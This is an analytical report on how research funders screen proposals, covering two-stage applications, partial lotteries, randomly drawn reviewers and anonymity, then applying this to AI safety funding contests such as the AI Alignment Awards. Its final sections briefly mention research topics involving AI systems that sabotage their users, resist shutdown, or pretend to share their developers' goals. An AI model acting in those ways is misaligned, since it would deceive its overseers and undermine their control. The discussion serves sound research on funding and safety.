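| Applications in the one-stage period | 594 | 912 |
| Applications in the two-stage period | 668 | 1,090 |
| Share invited to write a full proposal | 28% (184) | 37% (400) |
| Change in number of applications | None reported | 20% more per round |
| Applicants' time | 38% less | Not measured |
| Reviewing | 28% less reviewer time | 29% lower cost per round |

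The Norwegian figures come from *Improving the efficiency of research proposals evaluation* (Seeber, Svege and Hesselberg, 2024). In a separate article, Seeber reports that a long proposal took applicants 37 working days under the old system. Under the new one, a short proposal took 16.75 days and a long one 36. If the 36 days came on top of the 16.75, the average saving would be about 28%. If the 36 days included the work on the short proposal, the saving would be about 40%, which is closer to the published 38%. The estimate of how long applicants spent under the old system rests on survey answers from only 94 of the 594 applicants.

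At the NIHR, the cost of a round fell by 29%, from £148,908 to £105,342. The 40% figure in UKRI's review appears to be the same saving divided by the new, lower cost. The number of outside expert reviews per round fell from 423 to 208. But nearly half the money saved came from cutting ten regional panels to eight, and the programme had already been cancelling some panel meetings because it had too few applications.

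Morgan and colleagues describe the new process as less burdensome for everyone, but the length of the forms makes that doubtful for applicants. The old form allowed up to 10,000 words. The new outline allows 4,500 and the full form 15,000, so with 37% of applicants writing both, the average limit is still about 10,000 words per applicant. Word limits are a crude measure of effort, and rejected applicants did benefit, since they wrote less and heard 79 days sooner, but successful applicants waited 74 days longer. All four of the study's authors had worked for the programme or sat on its panels.

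Short outlines can also attract more applicants. In *Insights into the relative efficiency of one- and two-stage research funding processes*, Hulkes expects this whenever the first stage takes less effort. Morgan and colleagues report that when the National Science Foundation adopted two stages in one scheme, applications rose by 28% and the overall success rate fell from 14–20% to 8–9%. Applicants who reached the second stage still had better odds than before.

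Australian funders have shortened applications too. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a scheme at the Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation that combined a short form with simplified scoring, faster review and interviews for shortlisted applicants. Morgan and colleagues cite a study by Australia's main medical research funder in which a similar approach saved time for applicants and reviewers. PCORI, an American funder of research on medical treatments, tried two rounds of review but went back to one, according to the systematic review.

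### Whether the right proposals survive

Reviewers at Foundation Dam agreed more about short proposals than they had about long ones. Seeber suggests that reviewers may avoid extreme scores when they have little to go on, or that long proposals may tire them and make their scores more erratic. The foundation also cut its assessment criteria from nine to four when it shortened the proposals, so length may not be the cause.

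Reviewers agree more when they avoid extreme scores, but this would hurt unconventional proposals. A champion rule helps a proposal only if somebody scores it highly, and a reader who has seen two pages of an unfamiliar idea may give it a middling score.

The short proposals that passed still scored well in their long versions, but their ranking changed. Some change is inevitable, because proposals that have passed a screen are close in quality and reviewers' scores are noisy. Still, the change suggests that the ranking near the cutoff was also partly luck. Nobody can check how the proposals below the cutoff would have scored at full length, because only the 184 that passed had long versions.

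The British data can be used to estimate roughly how well outlines predict later reviews. Outside experts gave full proposals an average of 6.46 out of ten under the old system and 6.82 under the new one, a rise of 0.36 points. Morgan and colleagues think the rise may come from applicants improving their proposals after feedback on the outline. If it came entirely from selection instead, the correlation between the outline panel's ranking and the outside experts' would be only about 0.3. The old scores had a standard deviation of 1.20, so picking the best 37% of outlines would have raised the average by about 1.2 points if the two rankings had matched exactly.

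That figure could be too low, because experts may have judged proposals against others they had recently seen, and the extra applicants may have been weaker. But if feedback did improve the proposals, the true correlation was lower than that figure.

The programme funded about 18% of applications. Under the normal model, if the correlation between the two stages were 0.3, the outline stage would reject nearly half of the proposals that would have ranked in the top 18% on full review. If the stages agreed as closely as the two NeurIPS committees did in 2021, the outline stage would reject about a quarter of them. The NIHR may reject fewer than either figure because the same panels judge both outlines and full proposals, but a panel's prejudices therefore affect both decisions.

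The two-stage system also made one earlier screen more lenient. Staff and panel chairs used to turn away 10% of applications as out of scope or uncompetitive, with almost no feedback. Under the new system, they turned away 1%, and a panel of 15 to 20 people judged the rest. An unusual application that risks looking off-topic may be safer when a panel judges its outline than when staff check it quickly.

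### What reviewers look for in an outline

Full proposals may add little to funding decisions. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (2024) reports an experiment at the Dutch Research Council, in a competition for early-career grants of €800,000. All panellists saw each applicant's CV, but a random half also saw the full proposal, while the other half saw a one-paragraph summary instead. Withholding the proposals had no detectable effect on the rankings.

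This is encouraging for a funder that wants to save time, but less so for a newcomer with an odd idea. Both groups saw the CVs, and panellists who mostly ranked people by their records would also produce this result. Forscher's team likewise found that NIH reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about a project's significance or innovation. The experiment did not test a screen that hides names and CVs, which would have to rely on the paragraph alone. A comparison of whole rankings could also miss a large effect of the full text on a few unusual proposals, just as an average could hide a student bias against rare papers.

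Reviewers may also apply different criteria to short and long documents. In *Inside the Funding Process*, Kolarz and Machado (2025) studied the Austrian Science Fund's Emerging Fields scheme, which seeks research that breaks with established ideas. The scheme's first call drew 45 applications and funded five. A jury of 16 international experts judged three-page outlines, outside reviewers then judged full proposals, and finally shortlisted teams presented their ideas to the jury.

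Kolarz and Machado used GPT-4 to analyse 87 reviews of outlines and 53 of full proposals. For each review, the model ranked four topics by word count, giving 3 points to the topic with the most words and 0 to the one with the fewest. People checked a fifth of the results and found none that were plainly wrong.

| Average points | Outlines | Full proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.26 | 1.25 |
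| Scientific quality | 0.61 | 2.19 |

Reviewers wrote most about novelty when assessing outlines and about scientific quality when assessing full proposals. Kolarz and Machado conclude that a short first stage protects original ideas whose methods are still unfinished, because it leaves no room for the detail that reviewers would otherwise criticise.

The other half of their analysis makes this less certain. They recorded whether each review was positive about each topic. Among outlines, 70% of reviews of successful applications were positive about novelty, compared with 30% for unsuccessful ones. For scientific quality, the figures were 67% and 24%, a slightly larger gap. Reviewers wrote little about quality at the outline stage, but their opinion of it was tied to success at least as closely as their opinion of novelty. The gap for novelty was also almost the same for outlines as for full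 proposals. So the amount reviewers write about a topic is not a good guide to how much weight it carries.

The two stages of the Austrian scheme differed in more than document length. The funder intended the first stage to reward novelty, and different people reviewed each stage. The results show that reviewers can concentrate on novelty when a funder designs a stage for that purpose, but not that they will do so whenever a document is short. At the European Research Council, whose first stage also uses a short proposal, applicants with a highly novel record fared no better in that stage than in the second.

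### Cheap applications against room to explain

The argument for short first stages is that they let people take more chances. *Optimizing NIH 2025* (2025) recommends testing a one-page first phase at the NIH. It also reports that funders who use two phases have the impression that this makes unconventional ideas easier to recognise, whatever the applicant's reputation. One objection is that an unfamiliar method may need more than two pages of explanation.

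Foundation Dam's figures show how these two effects trade off. If a researcher's odd idea has a 5% chance of a grant under a one-stage system, and each attempt takes 37 days, the researcher spends an average of 740 days writing for each grant won. If the idea instead has a 10% chance of passing an outline stage and a 50% chance after that, the overall chance is still 5%, but the average attempt takes about 20 days, so each grant takes about 410. If the short format hides the idea's merits and halves its chance of passing the outline stage, the total returns to about 740 days. Long shots gain so much from shorter applications that an outline could halve their chances before the researcher would be worse off per day of writing.

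For the funder, though, if the outline stage halves the chances of unconventional proposals, twice as many must be submitted for the same number to be funded. Applications rose by 20% at the NIHR and 28% at the National Science Foundation, and did not change at Foundation Dam. The two increases would offset a fall of about a fifth in each proposal's chances. Unconventional applicants may have responded more strongly than others, since they had the most to gain, but the British and Norwegian comparisons did not record who the extra applicants were or what they proposed.

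UKRI's review lists two-stage applications among the changes for which there is plenty of evidence. That evidence covers time, cost and agreement, but not lost ideas. To learn about those, a funder would have to invite a random sample of rejected applicants to write full proposals anyway, and let them compete for the money. This would take more work than auditing a conference, because the full proposals do not yet exist. At 36 days each, 60 proposals would take 2,160 days of applicants' time, a little under a quarter of what Foundation Dam's system saved its 668 applicants.

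## Would a lottery lose fewer unconventional proposals?

Funders that use lotteries almost always have people reject the weaker proposals before the draw, so a lottery can help an unconventional proposal only if it gets past those readers. In Germany and Britain, grant winners became more diverse after funders introduced draws, and a 2026 evaluation in Austria also looked for an effect on novelty. None of this evidence shows that a draw led a funder to support more unconventional work.

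### Where the draw comes

The simplest lottery draws from all eligible proposals. Nobody judges merit, so no good idea is screened out, but a hopeless proposal has the same chance of funding as a brilliant one.

A partial lottery keeps some review. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used one since 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that Fellows check each application against a quality threshold. About 60% pass and enter the draw, and the rest are rejected. In 2025 the Academy made 212 awards from 1,200 applications, so an application that entered the draw had a roughly 29% chance of funding.

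Some funders use a lottery only for proposals near the funding line. The Swiss National Science Foundation tried this in its postdoctoral mobility fellowships between 2018 and 2020, then extended it to all its schemes, according to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used*. It draws lots only as a last resort, when reviewers and panel debate cannot separate proposals. By then, the ordinary process has rejected everything clearly below the line.

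Two schemes for risky ideas combine a jury's choice with a lottery. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes the Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! programme. In each round, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals, and the foundation drew the same number again by lot from all those the jury thought fundable. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme works in much the same way.

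A funder can also use a lottery to assign reviewers to each proposal instead of to pick the winners. The reviewers still screen every proposal.

When a draw follows a screen, a proposal's chance depends on how it fares in the screen compared with the average proposal:

chance of an award = overall success rate × (its chance of passing / average chance of passing)

The invented funder receives 200 proposals. Its junior reviewers pass 60, and it funds 20. The table applies different selection designs to the three invented proposals used earlier.

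| Design | Ordinary | Unconventional, and experts like it | Unconventional, and experts dislike it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior screen, then experts | 48% | 12% | 2% |
| Junior screen, then a draw | 27% | 7% | 7% |
| Experts read everything | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Draw among all 200 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Replacing expert review with a lottery after the junior screen hurts unconventional proposals that experts would have liked. These proposals have already passed the junior reviewers, who were the most likely to reject them, and now lose the experts, who were the most likely to support them. The lottery helps proposals that experts dislike. A lottery at the final stage therefore addresses prejudice among experts but not among junior reviewers.

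### The case for drawing lots

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose a partial lottery for the NIH. If the budget covered 10% of applications, reviewers would put perhaps the top 20–30% into a pool, and a computer would draw the winners. Applications that were not drawn could enter the next draw four months later without revision, and each researcher could have only one entry at a time. Fang and Casadevall keep peer review as the first filter because they think experts can still recognise projects that are infeasible or badly conceived. They argue that a draw would reduce favouritism towards established fields and the power of a single hostile reviewer, which grows as success rates fall.

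In a simple model, a lottery could nearly double the chances of strong unconventional proposals. Suppose reviewers mark every unconventional proposal down by one standard deviation, about the size of the adjusted novelty penalty at the medical school, and otherwise judge perfectly. If the funder supported only the top-scoring 10% of proposals, it would fund about 11% of the unconventional proposals that belong in that group. If it instead drew at random from the top-scoring 30%, about 64% of them would enter the draw and a third of those would be funded, or 21% overall. The cutoff for entering the draw would still exclude more than a third of them, and conventional proposals of the same quality would go from certain funding to a one-in-three chance.

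The second argument concerns wasted effort. In *Contest models highlight inefficiencies of scientific funding*, Gross and Bergstrom (2018) treat grant applications as a contest in which researchers spend time on proposals instead of science. They find that when few proposals can be funded, the lost effort may be worth about as much as the research the money supports.

A draw gives researchers less reason to polish their applications. If a grant is worth 100 days of work to a researcher, then better writing that lifts the application over the funding line is worth up to 100 days. If crossing the line only brings a one-in-three chance in a draw, the same improvement is worth at most 33 days. The University of Washington (2019) reports that Gross and Bergstrom also see other remedies, such as funding established researchers on their past record and using a partial lottery for early-career researchers.

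The argument most relevant to unorthodox research comes from *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, in which Avin, a philosopher of science, simulates a community of scientists exploring a landscape of possible projects. Peer reviewers judge projects from past experience, so they tend to keep the community close to what it already knows, while random choice sends some scientists further away. Random allocation did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes. Size matters because there is a trade-off between exploring new areas and making good use of known ones. The result also depends on how much the model limits reviewers' vision, and people disagree about how limited real reviewers' vision is.

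Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, argues that peer review is already partly a lottery. He cites a study by Graves and colleagues of 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder. They repeatedly resampled each panel's scores to see whether the average might have fallen on the other side of the funding line. About 61% of proposals were never funded, 9% were always funded, and 29% were funded in some resamples but not others. Graves and colleagues suggest that a funder might openly draw lots for this last group.

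A draw among proposals near the funding line would probably miss many unconventional ones. It deals with uncertainty about scores, and a prejudice that reviewers share doesn't show up as uncertainty. In the medical-school experiment, as Avin notes, novelty lowered scores without making them more variable. Suppose the funding line is 7 out of 10, and a proposal that deserves 7.5 receives scores close to 6 from every reviewer because none of them likes its method. Resampling the scores would place it firmly among the rejects, so it would not enter the draw.

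### What a draw gives up

If reviewers can tell which proposals are better, a lottery discards that information. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* makes this objection and reports that peer review, though far from perfect, predicts future impact substantially better than chance, especially for the most influential papers.

How much a funder loses depends on which proposals go into the draw. Scores barely predicted citations among the best-scoring fifth of NIH grants, so a lottery within that group would lose little, at least by that measure. The very top scores were an exception, which is a reason to fund the few outstanding proposals outright, as the German and Austrian juries do. A draw among all eligible proposals would lose much more, because reviewers are better at recognising weak proposals than at ranking strong ones.

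Another worry is that applicants will stop taking care with their proposals. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about the Austrian scheme for *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*. Some said that revising a proposal after peer review improves it, and that a lottery makes such revision less important. The evaluation also found that rejected applicants tended to resubmit with minor changes or switch to another idea.

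There is little evidence that lotteries change how people write proposals. In a survey of applicants to a New Zealand lottery, which Vingre and colleagues cite, 69% said the lottery had not changed their approach and 75% said it had not changed the time they spent. Some effort may be useless anyway. An Australian survey that Avin describes found no link between time spent on a proposal and success, and estimated that ten extra days would raise the chance of funding by at most 2.8%.

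These answers also weaken the argument about wasted effort. Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose by about 70% after it introduced the draw. For the total time spent on applications to stay the same, each applicant would have had to spend about 40% less, but most of the New Zealanders reported no change.

Public funders also have to justify their choices. Critics at a 2022 conference on the German scheme said that funding decisions must always be based on scientific quality, and that anything else risks being arbitrary. Among the Austrian applicants, 81% of winners and 57% of losers found a partial lottery acceptable for the programme, but about half of each group associated it with a greater risk of funding poor projects. Fang and Casadevall argue that the present system is already a lottery without the benefits of being random, and that an open draw would show politicians how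 much good research goes unfunded. The German Council of Science and Humanities also argued in 2017 that funders of heavily oversubscribed programmes may find individual decisions hard to justify.

### What happened when funders drew lots

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to use a partial lottery. Since 2013 it has awarded its Explorer Grants, which are meant for transformative ideas, by drawing at random from a shortlist that reviewers approve. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues compared winners and losers of the draw, 88 researchers in all, over an average of 3.8 years. According to an account from the University of Oxford, the results were inconclusive on whether funding affects later output. Even a clear result would not have shown how unconventional ideas fared in the shortlisting, because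 the study measured only the effect of funding on researchers.

In *Funding by lottery*, Barnett (2016) warned that gathering enough data to show meaningful differences might take at least a decade. He also pointed out that a lottery gives a funder ideal data for studying the effect of its grants, because only chance separates the winners from the losers.

The British evidence is about who applies and who wins. After the draw was introduced, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. Black or Black British researchers rose from 3% to 4% of applicants and from 2% to 3% of award holders. In both groups the share of awards rose about as much as the share of applicants, so most of the change seems to come from who applied. A fair draw gives every entrant the same odds, so if the remaining gap between the two shares is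 more than chance, it must arise in the quality check. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly to allow more time to study the resulting research. It has not published anything on whether the projects are less conventional.

At the Volkswagen Foundation, women led one in six successful proposals before the draw began in 2017 and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applicants. Knoke links the rise to career stage, since early-career researchers benefited from the draw and more of them are women. The foundation also reports that 60% of projects produced publications, whether the jury or the draw had chosen them. This gives some reassurance about quality, but it is a crude measure because it counts any publication, and routine projects can lead to publications as easily as radical ones. In a survey, 80% of grant holders agreed that the procedure offers better opportunities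 for high-risk research, but this is their opinion, and nobody measured how unusual the proposals were.

The German draw also came very late in the selection process. More than 5,000 researchers applied over eight rounds, an average of more than 600 a round, and the foundation's staff shortlisted 80 to 120 each time. The staff therefore removed about four-fifths of the proposals or more before the jury saw any. Many of those presumably did not fit the programme, but if the staff misjudged an unusual one, it never reached the draw.

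The Austrian evaluation is the only one to examine novelty directly. The 1000 Ideas programme has received 1,135 applications since it began and funded 107. Two members of the fund's scientific board read each anonymous proposal and score it from 1 to 5. In one recent call with about 220 applications, 50 to 60 scored well enough for two members of an international jury to review them. The jury then selects some proposals for immediate funding and labels others worthy, and the board chooses about as many again by lottery from the worthy group.

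Vingre and colleagues asked applicants whether they agreed that their idea was risky, with a significant chance of failure. Of those whose proposals the jury funded outright, 57% strongly agreed, compared with 46% of those in the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. The jury, which was told to look for radical ideas, seems to have chosen proposals at least as risky as those it left to the draw. But the first two groups contained only 30 and 39 people, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Confirming a gap of that size would take roughly 320 people in each group, or three decades of grants at the current rate.

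They also compared applicants' earlier publications with their success. For each standard deviation increase in the diversity of fields their papers cited, applicants were 2 percentage points less likely to win outside the draw and 10.5 points more likely to win within it. Vingre concludes in *Funding high-risk research* that the lottery changes what gets funded and gives more weight to exploratory research.

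The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. A fair draw picks proposals at random, so it cannot favour applicants with diverse references. If these applicants won more often within the draw, that was most likely chance. The evaluation describes the result as indicative because so few proposals entered. Another estimate from the same analysis implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in "disruption", a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on, raised the chance of winning the draw by 53 percentage points, which could not happen in a fair draw.

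The 2-point drop outside the draw is more informative because it reflects people's decisions. It suggests that readers slightly disfavoured applicants with unusual records, even in an anonymous competition for radical ideas. A draw prevents a further penalty at the last step but cannot undo earlier ones.

Later results don't settle the question either. The citation impact of funded applicants' later papers varied more in the Austrian 1000 Ideas programme than in the fund's mainstream one, with standard deviations of 3.01 and 2.45 after adjustment. Vingre and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier research. But the figure for unsuccessful 1000 Ideas applicants was 2.97, so the programme may attract people whose results vary more. Funded applicants' work became slightly more interdisciplinary than that of unsuccessful applicants, which suggests that the grants changed their research. The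 evaluation does not report whether this change differed between applicants the jury chose and those who won the draw.

### Choosing the readers at random

Fang and Casadevall complain that members of NIH panels usually serve for four years, which lets a few people influence a whole field. A funder could weaken that influence by drawing each proposal's reviewers from a large pool. This would also stop applicants from steering their work towards friendly reviewers, as one author at IJCAI 2020 did by using misleading keywords.

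Suppose one qualified reviewer in five is open to an unfamiliar method, and a programme officer always sends such proposals to the same three sceptics. If three readers were drawn at random instead, a proposal would have a 49% chance of getting at least one open reader, but only a 10% chance of getting at least two. Random selection would therefore help much more under a champion rule, where one reader's support is enough, than under a majority vote.

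A randomly chosen reviewer may know little about the topic, so the funder would have to draw from people able to understand the proposal. Random assignment also doesn't remove a prejudice that the whole pool shares. The medical school assigned its reviewers at random, and they still appear to have marked down the most novel proposals. If a funder drew its junior screeners at random from a single department's students, it would change little.

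### Golden tickets and hidden names

A golden ticket is another name for the wildcard that some funders give their panel members. It draws on a reviewer's knowledge, unlike a lottery, and is rationed, unlike an ordinary champion rule, so a generous reviewer cannot approve everything. So far, wildcards have produced few of the Volkswagen Foundation's grants and none of the Austrian Science Fund's, and nobody has shown whether they go to more unusual projects. A reviewer may hesitate to use one because colleagues will know whom to blame if the project fails.

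The 1000 Ideas programme has a gentler version. If a proposal's average score is too low but its two scores differ by more than two points (a 5 and a 2, for example), it goes into a separate group, which any jury member may look through. About ten proposals qualified in the recent call. Jury members can also pick up a proposal that both board members disliked and ask the jury to discuss it. But nobody has to read these proposals, whereas every proposal in the top group gets two jury reviews.

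Anonymity is more popular than the lottery. In the Austrian survey, 97% of winners and 85% of losers found anonymity acceptable for the programme. It may especially help unconventional newcomers, since the European Research Council's penalty for a record of novel work was strongest for early-career applicants and those outside top institutions. But anonymity cannot remove a dislike of the idea itself, as in the medical school study, where reviewers did not know who had written the proposals they scored.

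Applicants' identities are also hard to hide in a small country. One Austrian reviewer, who said that only seven other people in the field could do similar work, had guessed one applicant correctly and another wrongly. The jury chair was more concerned about the first stage, because the board members who run it know the Austrian researchers. The evaluation recommends a separate, professionally supported first stage with readers who do not know the applicants. This would better protect anonymity, but readers who know less about the research may be quicker to reject an unfamiliar method. The Austrian fund (FWF) plans to keep anonymous review and the option of a lottery.

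A funder worried about its junior screen could use the lottery to choose some of the rejects for expert review, rather than to choose winners from the proposals that pass. If the invented funder did this with 20 of its 140 rejects, the unconventional proposal that experts like would have about a 19% chance of an award, up from 12%. The experts would spend 480 hours reviewing instead of 360.

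## How does this apply to AI safety research, where standards are unsettled?

AI safety funders and contests screen proposals much as those in other fields do, but senior AI safety researchers disagree about what good work looks like. They may therefore disagree about whether a rejection was a mistake, so no single panel can settle how many good proposals screening discards. The clearest example of junior screening in the field is the AI Alignment Awards of 2022–2023, whose organisers published no figures on how well the screening worked.

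### Is AI alignment "pre-paradigmatic"?

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers often call it "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, meaning a set of concepts, methods and model achievements, so they mostly agree on which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton.

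Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, describes that theory and alignment more generally as pre-paradigmatic in its short definition of the term, *Pre-paradigmatic*. But it adds that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems, and that much of their work is finding the right definitions.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism that work on aligning AI with human values is vague and lacks clear guidelines for deciding which AI behaviour is acceptable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI researchers want systems that perform tasks well, so they can measure progress on shared benchmarks. Safety researchers want to prevent certain harms entirely, such as humans losing control of advanced AI, and progress towards that is harder to measure. The paper recommends extreme rigour, including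 very conservative inference. Reviewers who applied this standard to short proposals would probably favour experiments on existing models over speculative theory.

Even the boundaries of the field are disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses defining AI safety research simply as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, but argues that researchers and governance organisations use a different definition in practice. A reviewer with a narrow view of the field may reject a proposal as off-topic without considering how good it is.

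Not everyone thinks the field lacks a paradigm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes an "AI Safety paradigm" whose technical agenda grew out of five problems, including reward hacking and safe exploration. Other critics argue that Kuhn's theory has little empirical support beyond his own case studies, and that it suits sciences aimed at discovery better than a field trying to build something.

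Standards probably vary within the field. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) describes the technical research that this large American grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to fund. One topic is control evaluations, which test whether people could safely use an AI system that was trying to sabotage them. A proposal had to include realistic tasks, a team that designs safeguards and an opposing team that plays the hostile AI. A student could check for most of that. For conceptual work on AI risk, the grantmaker wanted clear writing and deep engagement with existing arguments. A student would find it much harder to judge whether a new argument is good.

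### Two expert panels can give one screen two miss rates

Suppose the invented funder asks two panels from rival schools of thought to read all 200 of its proposals. Each panel would fund 20, but they agree on only eight. The junior reviewers learned the field from the first school. They pass 60 proposals, including seven of those eight, 11 of the 12 that only the first panel would fund, and two of the 12 that only the second panel would fund.

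| | First panel's choices | Second panel's choices | Wanted by either panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors pass | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| Juniors reject | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 55% | 38% |

If the first panel alone read an audit sample of the rejected proposals, the funder would conclude that its screen was excellent. It would learn about the other losses only if experts from both schools read the sample, and even then it would not know which school was right.

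Grant recommendations made to the investor Jaan Tallinn give some idea of how far experts in this field can differ. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the sums that 12 evaluators in three tracks recommended for each organisation. The Main Track, with six evaluators, and the Freedom Track, with three, each recommended about $14–15 million in total, but only two organisations were in the top ten of both. For Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, the Main Track recommended $1,245,000 and the Freedom Track $26,000. For PIBBSS, which runs a research fellowship, the Main Track recommended $12,000 and the Freedom Track $1,002,000.

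These gaps exaggerate the disagreement, partly because the tracks had different remits, although the fund reports that evaluators often went outside them. Evaluators also estimated the value of each additional dollar, so one track had less reason to support an organisation that another would already fund. The list also includes work outside AI safety, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the money at about 86%.

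Tallinn can defer to the fund's evaluators separately, so an organisation can receive money because a few of them value it highly, much as under a champion rule. The fund also created an artificial evaluator that averaged everyone's preferences. This evaluator recommended money for only about a third of the listed organisations and nothing for PIBBSS. But it controlled only about a tenth of the total, so a larger budget would have reached more organisations.

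### The AI Alignment Awards

The contest, which Open Philanthropy funded, offered prizes for work on two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, or how to design advanced AI systems that people can still turn off. Researchers call a system that accepts this kind of correction "corrigible". *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* names people who had never worked on alignment as the main target audience.

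Under the rules first posted on the contest's website, about ten undergraduate and graduate students would screen every essay without seeing the author's name, and essays scoring at least 85 out of 100 would advance. About five senior researchers and directors of alignment organisations would then judge these essays, also blind and by the same criteria.

A reader noticed that these rules contradicted the rest of the website, which named four researchers as judges and set a limit of 500 words instead of 1,000. The organisers replied that they had posted an old version by mistake. They explained that students would screen the entries only if there were many, and would send those above a cutoff to the senior judges. If a 500-word entry was promising, the organisers would often ask for something longer.

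The contest drew 118 entries and had two rounds of judging. Thomas Larsen, Lauro Langosco, David Udell and Peter Barnett judged the first round, and Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth judged the second. Seven entries won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and five more received $1,000 each.

At least one first-round judge had relevant expertise. Langosco was a PhD student, but he had led the first paper on goal misgeneralization and knew that problem at least as well as most senior researchers. The website had originally listed him alongside the three senior judges.

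The organisers' two posts don't include scores, the number of entries that advanced, or how often the judges agreed. Under the early rules, every entry that reached the second round would have won at least $1,000. Twelve entries won that much, so perhaps only 12 advanced, but the organisers may have dropped this rule along with the others.

The number of entries that passed the first round is missing, and it matters a great deal. Suppose the two rounds agreed as closely as the two NeurIPS committees did in 2021, and the senior judges would have chosen seven winners from all the entries. Under the normal model, the first round would have missed about 55% of those winners if it passed 12 entries, and about 18% if it passed 40.

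With only 118 entries, the screen may not have saved much time. At 15 minutes per 500-word entry, an expert would need about 30 hours to read them all, or three senior judges could split them at about ten hours each. Even at $200 an hour, that would cost about $6,000, less than a tenth of the roughly $66,000 in prizes. But some entries came with long attachments, and at an hour per entry the total would rise to 118 hours. The organisers also had to plan before they knew how many people would enter, and the early rules set aside enough money to pay 500 second-round entrants.

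### Objections to both panels

People who commented on the announcement criticised the senior judges at least as much as the students. One machine-learning researcher counted only one first-author paper at a top conference in the field among the four named judges, and thought outsiders would conclude that no senior researcher took alignment seriously. Sam Bowman, another machine-learning researcher, expected the judging to be fair but worried that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would look suspicious to established scientists.

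The organisers replied that they had chosen judges from the few researchers who had thought hard about these two problems. They agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, other things being equal, but said nobody had yet defined the problems well enough for precise marking. They invited suggestions for more judges. The first critic was not persuaded, and guessed that more than 60% of his own lab would react as he had described.

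Koen Holtman, who has written several papers on corrigibility, objected to both rounds. He found it strange to expect meaningful progress from 500-word essays that students would judge first. He also associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, which he called a minority opinion, and wondered what would happen to less radical proposals. He offered to join the panel, and the organisers asked him to send details. The final second-round panel consisted of three of the four judges named at the start.

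If Holtman was right about the senior judges, removing the junior screen would have done little to help the proposals he had in mind. His concern also shows that whether a proposal is unconventional depends on who reads it. Most machine-learning researchers might consider a modest engineering proposal conventional, while a panel that expects a revolution might consider it misguided.

### What the marking scheme rewarded

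The early rules gave 25% of the marks for understanding a core problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal addresses such a problem or otherwise advances alignment, and 25% for explaining its limitations. None of the marks were specifically for originality.

A reader applying the first criterion could easily penalise an unfamiliar framing, because they have to decide what the core problem is. Holtman believed that researchers had mostly solved the technical side of corrigibility, and that the main open question was how to make companies use the solutions. Other commenters replied that his methods worked for simplified mathematical agents but might not work for real systems. If someone had submitted an essay based on Holtman's view, a student who agreed with the other commenters might have concluded that the author did not understand the problem.

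With a cutoff of 85, one low mark would be hard to offset. An essay that received half marks for understanding would need 97% of the remaining marks to advance. An essay that received less than 70% for how the proposal helps would fail even with full marks for everything else.

The phrase "otherwise advances" let authors win the largest share of the marks without accepting the judges' list of problems, but readers still had to recognise the advance. The marks for limitations were probably the least risky for an unusual idea, because authors can admit that it is untested. Several winners described serious weaknesses in their own work.

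One winning entry shows how much a proposal's assessment can depend on the reader. In a paper that won $5,000, Paul de Font-Reaulx argued that AI systems could predict people's preferences better by learning how some of a person's values serve that person's other values. Wentworth restated the idea in standard technical language, called it interesting and new to him, and noted that the paper did little to develop it technically. A reader who could not restate the idea that way might have seen only the missing technical detail.

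Senior judges also rewarded work that questioned their assumptions. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for proving theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard and then arguing for dropping one of the theorems' assumptions, that an agent's preferences are complete. Soares, who led the 2015 paper on which the contest was based, praised this approach. But these examples are all winning entries, and nobody outside the contest can check whether the first round rejected entries that challenged the field more deeply.

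### How other safety funders choose

Small contests can do without a screen. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people itself and awarded $70,000. It planned to publish summaries of the proposals with counterexamples, or cases in which each would fail. Looking for counterexamples is a clearer task than deciding whether an essay advances the science. But one research group set this standard, and its contest may have no place for a proposal that rejects the group's way of posing the problem.

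In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for arguments that might change its views about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and that judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. One winner argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, has less than a 1% chance of arising by default. Judges can evidently reward disagreement when a contest is designed to find it, but the prizes don't show how many good challenges they missed.

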